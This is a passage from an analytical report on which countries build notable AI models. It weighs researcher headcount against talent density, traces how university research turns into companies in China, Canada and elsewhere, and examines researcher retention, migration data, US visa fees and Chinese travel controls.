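If South Korea had the same ratio as Britain, its headcount would be about 36,500 and its density about 70 per 100,000. The builders' median density would then be 68, against 52 for the others, and their median headcount would be 32,900, against 9,200. Both measures would predict better than before, but headcount would still predict best. In 73 of the 90 pairs of a builder and a non-builder, the builder would have the larger headcount, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. However, correcting only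 South Korea favours the theory, since Zeki may undercount other countries too.

### Why the number of researchers matters more than the rate

In the conference count, France and China have about the same density of lead authors, but China has about 21 times as many lead authors and produced 35 notable models in 2025, while France produced one. If Hong Kong is counted as part of China, every country that produced a notable model that year is among the ten with the most lead authors. The other three in the top ten, Germany, Switzerland and Australia, produced none.

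A laboratory needs enough suitable people in one place, regardless of how many other people live around them. If Switzerland's population doubled without any researchers arriving or leaving, its talent density would halve, but its laboratories could hire the same people as before. A small country can therefore have a high density but few suitable people. Switzerland, Singapore, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark all have a higher density than the United States, but together they have 47,350 authors and inventors, slightly fewer than Germany.

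Only some of these people could work on a large language model. Healthcare, computer vision and software engineering are among the most common specialisms in Zeki's data. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty has the right skills. Finland would then have about 220 suitable people, Switzerland 500, Germany 2,400 and the United States 11,000. To match GPT-5's 483 contributors, a Swiss laboratory would have to hire nearly every suitable person in the country, leaving almost nobody to teach the next group or work for a competitor. An American laboratory would need less than 5% of the suitable people in the United States.

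Laboratories can recruit abroad, so the number of researchers in a country isn't a hard limit. But a laboratory in a small country would have to hire much of its team from abroad, outbidding employers where those people already live.

Density may still matter within a city. Researchers who work near one another can swap ideas and change employers without moving house, and both probably help laboratories to form. The relevant measure is how many researchers live within reach of each other, which a national average doesn't capture.

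### Large headcounts without notable models

India and Germany have the second- and third-largest headcounts in the table but no listed model. Part of the explanation is that the authors and inventors Zeki counts differ in their qualifications. In Britain 51% hold a doctorate, compared with 26% in Germany and a still lower share in India. If only people with doctorates count, Britain moves up to second place with 17,600. Germany has 12,500, Canada 11,500, India 9,300 and France 7,700. These figures make India's absence from the list of builders less surprising, but Germany still has more doctorate holders than Canada or France, each of which produced a notable model.

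The twenty countries other than the United States together have about 303,000 authors and inventors, 37% more than the United States, but they produced only 12 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States. Their researchers work under twenty governments and for many employers, few of which can pay for a large training run. American researchers also have access to far more computing power and private investment.

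The number of South Korean models listed in Stanford HAI's annual report rose from none in 2024 to one in 2025 and eight in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The number of Korean researchers can't have grown nearly eightfold in a year. Five of the eight models came from a government programme that began in 2025, so money and organisation are a more plausible cause than a sudden increase in talent.

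### Frontier models and the direction of cause

If only frontier models are counted, the United States and China are the only builders. China has the most lead authors and the United States the second most. The chance of picking the top two at random from Zeki's 21 countries plus China is 1 in 231. By density, the United States is eighth in Zeki's ranking, and China has fewer lead authors per inhabitant than most of the top ten. The evidence that headcount is a better predictor than density is therefore stronger for frontier models than for notable models in general.

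This is still weak evidence that headcount is the cause. The United States and China are also the world's two largest economies, so the same 1-in-231 odds apply to the theory that economic size matters most. Both countries also have large home markets, very large technology companies and plenty of capital, and neither two cases nor six are enough to separate the effects of these advantages. A statistical model would need to account for at least income, investment and computing power, and with so few builders it could fit almost any pattern.

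Neither talent measure predicts South Korea's third place well, at least in Zeki's data. In August 2026 the best model from outside the United States and China was Motif 3, a Korean open-weight model from Motif Technology, according to Money Today (2026). It scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The second-best model from outside those two countries was also Korean, Upstage's Solar Pro 4, which scored 42.

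Britain has played a larger role historically. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, an analysis of Epoch AI's database, attributes two thirds of all frontier releases to the United States, 7% to Britain and 4% to China. These shares use Epoch AI's compute-based definition and cover many years, so they understate China's present position. Britain ranks fourth for headcount in Zeki's data but only twelfth for density, which again suggests that headcount is the better predictor. However, much of Britain's share probably comes from DeepMind, and one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

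Causation may also run from laboratories to talent. A leading laboratory gives researchers a reason to move to a country, or to stay there after a doctorate. It also raises the figures directly, because Zeki counts people who have contributed to new models. When a company names the team behind a model, people who already lived in the country can be added to its headcount. A fairer test would compare talent in, say, 2015 with the models each country built over the following decade. Zeki's data go back far enough to do this, but the 2025 figures alone are not enough.

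### Density and the use of AI

The little evidence available doesn't support the idea that talent density predicts how readily a country adopts AI, even though specialists can help other firms to use it. According to Etzioni's *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise*, the United States ranks 23 places below the United Arab Emirates for AI adoption, although its density of authors and inventors is more than twice as high. American adoption is also about 13 percentage points lower than the country's income would suggest, the largest shortfall of any wealthy country. Etzioni points out that Americans can use the same tools as everyone else, on the same day and usually for free. Using a chatbot doesn't require local researchers, so it makes sense that the number of people who publish or invent would be a poor predictor of adoption. LinkedIn's broader measure might predict it better.

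## How university research becomes national AI capability

Many AI researchers start out in universities, though not always in the country where they end up. Governments pay for research groups, the groups train doctoral students, and the students take their skills into companies, some of which start near the university. A country can lose the benefit at any of these steps.

### From public money to companies

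Governments pay for much basic research because companies often have little reason to. A company that publishes a discovery pays for all the research, while its competitors can use the result for free. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a benefit to people or firms that did not pay for it.

The benefits of university training cross borders. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), public universities train most of the people who earn AI-related doctorates in the United States, and nearly half of all recipients of these doctorates are not American citizens. American taxpayers therefore help train people who may later work elsewhere, and American companies hire people whose first degrees other countries paid for.

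Doctoral training is slow. A professor who supervises five students at a time, each for five years, produces an average of one PhD graduate a year. A hundred such professors would need almost five years to train as many people as OpenAI credited for GPT-5. A school-leaver who starts a first degree today may need nine years to finish a doctorate. A new funding programme can therefore do little for a country's laboratories before the mid-2030s unless it recruits people who are already trained.

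Companies want these graduates partly because research papers leave so much out. A paper describes the method that worked and rarely mentions the attempts that failed. During a long training run, for example, a model's error can suddenly jump, and an engineer has to decide whether to wait for it to settle or go back to an earlier saved copy. People mostly learn that kind of judgement, which economists call tacit knowledge, by working beside someone who has it.

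### Star scientists in biotechnology

Much of the evidence that tacit knowledge keeps a new industry close to universities comes from biotechnology. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) summarises a project that Lynne Zucker and Marilynn Brewer began in 1988. The researchers defined a star as a scientist who, by 1990, had recorded more than 40 discoveries of genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries. Worldwide, 327 scientists qualified, and the researchers traced their employers and co-authors article by article.

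In the United States, biotechnology companies tended to start where and when star scientists were publishing. One possible reason is that people nearby hear about discoveries at seminars or in bars. Zucker and Darby tested this on companies in California. Those near universities with productive stars had more products in development, but the advantage was measurable only for companies whose own scientists had written articles with the stars.

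Zucker and Darby explain this by scarcity. At first only a few people have mastered a new technique, and everyone else has to learn it by working with them or with someone they have taught. The discoverers can therefore start companies or trade their help to existing ones. Their advantage fades once ordinary graduate programmes teach the technique. On this account, most of the early gain goes to the scientists and the companies they work with, wherever those companies are, and the government that paid for the research has no special claim to it.

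Nine of the ten American biotechnology start-ups that became most valuable had published articles with star university scientists by 1985. These collaborations may not explain all of the companies' success, since promising companies probably found it easier to attract stars.

National rules affected where the benefits of university research went. Professors at Japan's national universities could not start companies on the side, and until the 1990s financial regulations ruled out most venture capital. Established companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories instead. These collaborations helped the companies about as much as similar ones did in the United States, but less of the gain stayed near the university. Europe had a substantial share of the world's star scientists but less than 10% of the stars who had written articles with company employees or as employees themselves.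 Zucker and Darby suspect that Europe suffered from relying on national research institutes, whose scientists had fewer ties to companies.

Zucker and Darby later extended the work to 1,838 stars in all areas of science and technology between 1981 and 2004. According to the American innovation-policy group SSTI, the main result was that the more stars a region of the United States or a leading scientific country had, the more likely companies were to enter the same field there. The published version, *Movement of Star Scientists and Engineers and High-Tech Firm Entry* (2014), also finds that university articles and patents become more evenly spread over time. Both results fit the idea that know-how stays local for a while and then spreads.

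### Tests on AI in the United States

AI jobs have also grown faster near research hotspots. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) identified American hotspots that had produced at least 1,000 AI papers and patents before 2007, then followed job advertisements in 722 local labour markets until 2019. For every additional 200 km from the nearest hotspot, the share of advertisements asking for AI skills grew more slowly, by 17% of the median growth over seven years. The hotspots existed before these jobs were advertised, so the jobs cannot have created them, but the hotspots may have had other advantages, such as an established computer industry.

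Distance from papers mattered two to four times as much as distance from patents. Since anyone can read a paper anywhere, this may be because papers indicate where skilled people live. Hunt and colleagues could not establish how the knowledge travels. Journey times made no difference once they had accounted for distance, which is evidence against face-to-face collaboration as the route. State borders explained a fifth of the effect, perhaps because Americans prefer to move within their own state. Adding migration data did not remove the border effect, but those data were coarse.

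In *The Evolution of U.S. Entrepreneurial and Innovation Ecosystems in Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hsu and Subramanian (2024) followed 180,138 inventors with AI patents to find out what drew some of them to start-ups in other cities between 2001 and 2018. Inventors who cited twice as many patents from a city were about 23% more likely to move to a start-up there. An extra 100,000 computer science workers in the city raised the likelihood by 7.6%, while the supply of venture capital had no significant effect. Inventors may cite people they already know, so the citations could partly measure personal contacts. Even so, the results suggest that a region may struggle to attract AI inventors with venture capital alone.

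The papers and patents in both datasets come from companies as well as universities. *Exploring the Regional Spillover Effects of University AI Research* counts only university papers at 14 leading AI conferences. American regions with more of these papers had more AI start-ups, and the start-ups raised more venture capital.

The best causal evidence comes from universities that lost AI professors. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that students at these universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raise less money. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, and further tests made local economic shocks an unlikely explanation. These students had the same access to published research as anyone else, so they had evidently lost something that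 papers could not replace.

All of this evidence covers start-ups and jobs in one country before 2020. An AI start-up then could often manage with a few good people and a modest budget, so the results are weak evidence of who can afford to train a frontier model.

### China's graduates

China is the strongest example of the university route to AI capability. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors, 57% took their first degree in China, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% took it in the United States. The Economist separately counted half of the researchers at the 2025 conference as having started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Carnegie also has the higher figure for researchers now working in China, so its sample may lean slightly towards China, but both counts show a large increase in the share who started out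 there.

Most of China's lead over the United States comes from its size. China has about 4.1 times as many people and, by Carnegie's shares, 4.4 times as many NeurIPS authors when they are counted by country of first degree, so the two countries are almost equal per person. Chinese students are also roughly twice as likely as Western students to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, with about 40% doing so. Nine of the ten universities that taught the most NeurIPS authors as undergraduates are Chinese.

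Chinese universities now lead on several measures of research. Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities were the four largest contributors to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), The Star reported. Tsinghua also produces more AI patents and highly cited papers than the leading American universities, according to *Move over Harvard and MIT* (Fore, 2025). The White House found that China awards more AI-related doctorates than the United States and that the number is growing faster in China.

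China had fewer than 10,000 AI researchers in 2015 and 52,000 in 2024, according to a count reported in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and Peking University together employed or taught about 8,200 of them, five times as many as the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba.

### The people behind DeepSeek

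DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, is the best-known product of these universities. In January 2025 its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) described a fairly young team that included current students. Liang had already said that nobody who worked on V2, an earlier model, had returned from overseas. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the 2025 team as "entirely educated in China".

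The findings of the Hoover Institution's June 2026 study of DeepSeek's authors are more mixed. In the study, Zegart and Johnston update their 2025 paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They looked up each DeepSeek author in OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, and listed every institution that appeared beside the author's name.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
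|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with an American affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations have never had one outside China. A core team of 31 people appears on all seven papers, including ten who have only had Chinese affiliations. The 80 authors who have had American affiliations are the most cited, and most of them now work in China. Most of the 13 who spent five years or more in the United States also left the country.

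The Hoover Institution stresses that China now trains frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. That is true of many at DeepSeek, but the share with an American affiliation rose between the two editions. Of the 49 researchers with such an affiliation in the 2025 edition, 31 had spent only one year in the United States.

### How far author lists can be trusted

The percentages leave out 85 authors whose affiliations are unknown. If all 85 had spent their careers in China, the share who never left would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because in 2025 the authors without known affiliations had published very little and were probably junior staff.

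Author lists also include people who did no research. DeepSeek's V3 paper has 197 authors. About three quarters worked in research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or worked on business and compliance. The order and number of names reveal little about who made the important decisions.

Mistaken identity is a bigger problem. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet, and OpenAlex sometimes merges them. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked its records for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and found that it often attributed papers to the wrong person in all three regions. Under the name Zhang Zhiguo, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three people. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn,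 2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAlex seemed to have combined an author with a biomedical researcher.

The data on DeepSeek's authors show signs of the same error. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes a cancer centre, a children's hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, all unlikely employers for people who build language models. Zegart and Johnston also describe Liang as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. The number of core team members with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 to ten between editions. The 31 members should be the same in both editions, because anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five. Changes to the database are a likelier explanation for the drop than four people gaining a foreign affiliation within about a year.

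Merged records can add foreign institutions to people who never left China, so the true share who stayed is probably above 54%. They can also combine several people's citations. Some of the 80 authors with American affiliations may therefore have fewer American ties and fewer citations than their records show, which makes the finding that this group is the most cited less certain than the rest. There is also some error in the other direction, because OpenAlex doesn't show that someone studied abroad if they published nothing there.

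Checking biographies by hand avoids most of these problems. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, looked up 31 DeepSeek researchers, mainly those the papers name as core contributors (a different 31 from Hoover's core team), and found out where 22 of them had studied. Among those 22, all the R1 core contributors had studied only in China, except one who had visited Stanford. Two people on other projects had foreign doctorates, one from Australia and one from Texas. Brookings' "entirely" is therefore too strong for the company as a whole, though it may be nearly right for R1's core contributors.

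Of the 13 professors Allen identified as their advisers, eight had taken all their degrees in mainland China. He had expected that the professors, at least, had trained in the West. Researchers trained at China's universities could now train the next generation there. An American company also helped, since four of the 13 had worked for Microsoft's research division, three of them at its Asian laboratory.

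DeepSeek is only one company, and it deliberately hired locally. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, while Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

### Canada's early lead

Canada paid for neural-network research when few other countries thought it worthwhile. In 1987 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets much of its money from government, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to the University of Toronto. From 2004 CIFAR funded a small programme under Hinton that linked his group with Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Yann LeCun's in New York. The three later shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks.

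The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. The network had five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

Up to this point Canada had followed the route almost perfectly. Public money had supported a research group that trained exceptional students, and the professor and two students had formed a company in the same city. In 2013 they sold it to Google and went to work there, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* recounts. Sutskever later helped to found OpenAI in San Francisco. Zucker and Darby's account of scarcity would predict roughly this outcome. Very few people could do what Hinton's group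 did, so their skills were worth most to a company with the data and computers to use them, in this case an American one.

Canada kept a large research community, and Toronto's Cohere trains its own language models, but no Canadian company is at the frontier. Nobody can say precisely how much of the commercial gain went abroad, because Canadian companies also use neural networks and researchers elsewhere would probably have made the same discoveries eventually.

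Reaching the frontier also costs more than it used to. Hinton's university group needed only two gaming cards in 2012, but an equally good group could not reach the frontier on a research grant today.

### Whether capability follows university research

The timing of events in China fits the university route. Students who began a doctorate between 2015 and 2019, when the research workforce was growing quickly, would typically have finished between 2020 and 2024. DeepSeek published its first main paper in January 2024. But Chinese technology companies and state support for AI were growing over the same years. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, interviewed experts on Chinese AI and put government at the centre of the system, with large companies, start-ups and universities around it. The universities' contribution would be difficult to separate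 from the rest.

The sequence is slightly clearer in South Korea, where researchers were trained first and models followed once there was funding. KAIST, the country's leading technical university, rose twelve places in three years to become the third-largest source of top AI researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking. Researchers publishing at NeurIPS in 2025 must have begun their training years before the government programme that funded most of that year's Korean models.

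AI models also affect the research base they came from. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in early 2025 and 681 a year later. The group's membership changed between the two counts, but the Hoover Institution attributes part of the increase to the attention that DeepSeek's own 2025 papers received. Judging the team only by its 2026 citations would therefore overstate how eminent its members were when they built R1. Experts told Times Higher Education that DeepSeek's success could encourage more students to stay in China. China's AI companies have probably contributed to the strength of its universities in 2026.

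Several countries have excellent universities and no leading model. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University rank 13th and 16th in the Carnegie list, and ETH Zurich was on it in 2022 but has since dropped off. Zucker and Darby's work on Europe suggests that weak ties between scientists and companies could be the cause. China does not fit this explanation neatly, because its Academy of Sciences is a network of research institutes, and 53 of the 211 DeepSeek authors whom Zegart and Johnston could trace had a connection to it. However, the academy also awards doctorates, so its scientists train students who can leave for companies.

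Strong university research is therefore not enough to produce a frontier model, as Canada shows most clearly. Every frontier laboratory relies on university-trained people and on methods that academic researchers helped to invent, but those universities and researchers can be in other countries. Only 13% of NeurIPS authors took their first degree in the United States, yet the country has the three strongest developers. It does have excellent graduate schools, where many of the foreign students take their doctorates. A rich country with weak universities could in theory hire its whole team from abroad, but none has yet reached the frontier that way.

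## Which countries keep the researchers they train

A country's stock of researchers grows when universities train new ones or when people arrive from abroad. It shrinks when researchers emigrate, retire or change occupation:

stock next year = stock this year + newly trained + arrivals − departures − exits from the field

Suppose country A trains 1,000 researchers a year, 600 of whom emigrate on graduating, and attracts none from abroad. Each year it also loses a tenth of the researchers in the country, half to other countries and half to other work. The number of researchers stops changing when this annual loss equals the 400 graduates who stay, which happens at 400 ÷ 0.10 = 4,000. Country B trains only 300 a year but keeps 270 of them and attracts 530 from abroad. It loses 5% of its researchers each year, nearly all to other occupations, so the number settles at 800 ÷ 0.05 = 16,000. Country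 B therefore ends up with four times as many researchers as country A, although it trains less than a third as many.

### Retention at the 2025 conference

The retention rate is the share of researchers from a country who now work there. Among the NeurIPS 2025 authors in the Carnegie Endowment's sample, it was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe. China's rate was 57% in 2022. A German who moves to Paris presumably still counts as retained in Europe's figure, so the average European country probably keeps less than 60%.

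Combining these rates with each country's share of first degrees shows how differently the two largest countries fill their laboratories.

| % of all NeurIPS 2025 authors | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in the country | 57 | 13 |
| Took first degree there and still work there | 39 | 12 |
| Work there but took first degree elsewhere | 2 | 22 |
| All who work there | 41 | 34 |

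Nearly all the researchers in China earned their first degree there, while about two thirds of those in the United States earned theirs abroad. The United States keeps almost everyone it trains, but it would have a small research workforce if it relied on them alone.

Carnegie also gives a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures almost certainly add up moves over whole careers, some of them decades old, rather than one year's migration. The American share of workplaces exceeds the American share of first degrees by 21 percentage points, and 21% of a sample slightly larger than 10,000 is about 2,145. The same calculation works for China's 16-point deficit.

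Carnegie's 30-to-1 ratio for "talent flows" also compares stocks of researchers. For every researcher from the United States who works in China, 30 from China work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Since China produces more than four times as many researchers as the United States, a researcher from China is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a researcher from the United States is to work in China.

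Some of the rise in China's retention may come from the growth of NeurIPS rather than from researchers changing their plans. That growth has probably brought more students at Chinese universities into the sample, which raises the rate. The share of all authors who are from China and work abroad fell from about 20% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, but their number must have risen because the conference grew by much more than a tenth in those years. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points.

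### The Chinese researchers of 2019

Each conference sample contains different people, so comparing samples can't show how many individuals leave. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

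Of the 100 researchers, 87 stayed, a loss of about 2.3% a year. The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could be anywhere from 79% to 92%, but the result is close to the roughly 90% of Chinese doctoral students who have historically remained in the United States. Of the 87, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

Of the ten who returned to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, whose Kimi models are now among the closest rivals to the leading American models. A country can therefore keep nearly all of a group and still lose its most important member to a competitor.

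The follow-up covers people who had already reached the United States by 2019, but the larger change has been among those who never went. In the 2019 sample, 37% of researchers from China worked or studied at Chinese institutions and 56% at American ones. By 2025, the share at Chinese institutions had almost doubled. Few of those who had already emigrated went home, so most of the increase must come from younger researchers who stayed.

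### What fell by 89%

According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and it fell 80% in the last year. A country can still have many researchers after such a fall. If arrivals in country B fell by 89%, from 530 a year to 58, it would have only 3% fewer researchers after a year. After ten years it would have about 12,200, a quarter fewer than before but still three times as many as country A.

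However, the 89% may describe net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals. The AI Index chart shows net flow as a 12-month average. Its values are all whole numbers divided by twelve, so they are evidently people per month. If so, the American net gain fell from about 3,900 people a year at its peak in 2022 to 312 in 2025.

Net gain can fall much faster than arrivals. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, the net gain is 300. If arrivals then fall 15% to 850 and departures rise to 820, the net gain falls 90% to 30. Departures from the United States seem to have risen. Interface found more AI workers moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in its data.

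Late reporting probably also exaggerates the fall, because Zeki, which supplied the data, picks up many moves only after a delay. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) uses a much broader measure, counting anyone with a degree and at least one listed AI skill. It finds that moves across borders fell by only 12% in 2025, and by 19% among people with doctorates in any subject. The United States was still the leading destination for AI specialists, which would be surprising if arrivals had dropped by 80%.

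### Why India, Canada and Germany show losses

Converting Stanford HAI's monthly averages into yearly totals, and dividing by Zeki's headcounts, gives a sense of scale.

| Country | Net flow in 2025, people | % of headcount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | +0.14 |
| United Kingdom | +62 | +0.18 |
| Germany | −29 | −0.06 |
| Canada | −85 | −0.27 |
| India | −203 | −0.40 |
| Singapore | −31 | −0.47 |

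India's losses used to be much larger. The scale of its chart in the AI Index reaches −350 a month, while the American gain peaked at about 325 a month. Much of the fall in the American gain therefore probably comes from a drop in recorded migration from India. The gains and losses of all 21 countries in the data nearly cancel out, at +502 and −498, which suggests that the figures mostly cover moves among those countries and miss moves to and from China.

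Pay is the obvious reason for leaving India. Interface quotes a median salary for software professionals of $12,000 there and $131,450 in the United States. India is also the largest net exporter of highly skilled people overall, according to BCG, with about 357,000 leaving in 2025 and 132,000 arriving. Many of those arriving were probably Indians coming home.

Canada had a strong inflow of researchers around 2020 but a small net loss by 2025. Nearby American employers, which have more money and chips, are a plausible cause, and they drew away Hinton's group. But Canada has also dropped out of BCG's top three destinations for highly skilled people, so fewer arrivals may matter as much as more departures.

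Germany's net loss of 29 people is too small to need an explanation, because errors in a few dozen profiles could turn it into a gain. Other evidence suggests a gain. Interface reports that the share of Germany's AI workforce with a German degree rose from 46% to 49.8% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of Indian students at German universities grew by nearly 20%.

### Chips, grants and jobs in China

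Access to compute probably attracts researchers too, but nobody seems to have measured its effect separately. More than half of the 41 company employees Sheehan and Zhuang studied work for seven American technology giants, which own large numbers of AI chips. These firms also pay extremely well, so it's impossible to tell from these careers whether compute or pay mattered more.

American research funding affects student intake because grants pay for many doctoral places. Interface links large cuts in federal science spending to a drop in student arrivals over the past year of 46% from India and 26% from China. The government also tightened visa rules over the same period, so it is unclear from these figures how much each change contributed.

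For researchers from China, the obstacles started earlier. From 2018, students faced proposals for a complete ban and long delays in renewing visas. Prosecutors indicted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. These pressures evidently did not drive out many of the AI researchers already established in 2019, though they may have deterred others from coming.

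China's own AI industry gives graduates a reason to stay. Ten years ago, China had few jobs working on the most advanced AI, but several Chinese companies now train models close to the frontier. Carnegie names both these jobs and tighter American visa rules as likely causes of higher retention, without estimating how much each contributed.

Other destinations offer a partial test of the effect of American visa rules, which can't directly keep Chinese researchers out of Paris or Singapore. In Interface's data, the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce fell between April 2024 and September 2025 from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States, from 6.2% to 4.5% in France and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore. These relative falls of 27% to 29% are similar enough to suggest a common cause, which could be the attraction of China or a change in the underlying profiles. A drop of more than a quarter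 in 17 months is very fast compared with 2.3% a year in the 2019 group.

### American visas

Foreign graduates in the United States usually start work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work for up to three years after a science or technology degree. Many then need an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that an employer has to request. The Trump administration has tried to make both far more expensive, and courts have blocked part of the effort.

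In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with new H-1B petitions. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* limits the order to petitions filed from 21 September 2025, so it spared people who already had visas. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 after 20 states sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). Trump renewed it in September 2026 despite the ruling (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). In a separate case, a Californian judge then struck down the policies for implementing the fee because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

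The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is now using that procedure. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit on these visas. Universities are exempt from the limit, so companies would pay most of the fees. In October, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a graduate's initial OPT and $30,000 for any further period. DHS says these OPT fees are meant to combat fraud and protect American workers.

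If both rules took effect as proposed, the new fees for a graduate who used two periods of OPT and then moved to an H-1B would total $203,265, or about 18 months of the median American software salary. A frontier laboratory could afford that for someone it badly wanted, but many start-ups could not. The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) calls OPT America's most important pipeline for global talent. Alonso's *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (2026) reports that colleges would have to pay the OPT fee and that dozens told DHS they can't afford it.

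On 16 November a federal court overturned a DHS rule that limited foreign students to four years in the US, which is less time than most doctorates take. A separate DHS rule, on OPT, was not yet final when the union UE, which represents many graduate workers, published *Federal Court Overturns Rule Limiting International Higher Ed Workers’ Stays in U.S* (2026) on 24 November.

### Chinese travel limits

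China has made it harder for some researchers to leave. Earlier in 2026 its government began requiring leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. It had long applied such controls to executives of state companies and to scientists in sensitive fields. By late September it had told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) attributes this to Bloomberg's unnamed sources and notes that the measures are not a general ban on travel.

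Since 15 September, national rules have allowed China's authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on technology exports and may endanger "industrial or technological security". A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

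Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) also reports Bloomberg's warning that limiting specialists' travel abroad may backfire. Ambitious people may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to stop them. Researchers already abroad may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again. The controls could therefore help China keep more of its senior staff but leave it with fewer people to replace them.

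### How soon a change in flows reaches the laboratories

A smaller inflow of researchers would take many years to noticeably change the US total. If the net gain stayed at 312 people a year instead of returning to 3,900, the country would gain about 3,600 fewer researchers a year, or 1.6% of Zeki's headcount. After five years the shortfall would be about 8%, and the United States would still have roughly four times as many authors and inventors as India does today.

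The delay also depends on when in a career the obstacle arises. A student who stayed away in 2025 would have finished a master's degree in 2027 or a doctorate around 2030. The proposed OPT fees would affect people already studying in the United States, so companies could notice a shortage of new graduates within a year of a final rule. Because non-residents earn 67% of American master's degrees in AI software subjects, according to Interface, the fees are the quickest way for policy to reduce the supply of engineers.

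China's position changed faster because its graduates could go straight into Chinese laboratories, as most of DeepSeek's team did. If its retention rate had stayed at 57%, about 34% of NeurIPS 2025 authors would have worked in China instead of 41%. If the others had all gone to the United States, the American share would have been 41%, reversing the two countries' shares. Three years of higher retention were therefore enough to put China ahead in conference authors, though the strongest models still come from American companies.

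A few people can matter much sooner than these totals suggest. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about three years after Yang returned to China to found the company.

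## What defence research money does for civilian AI

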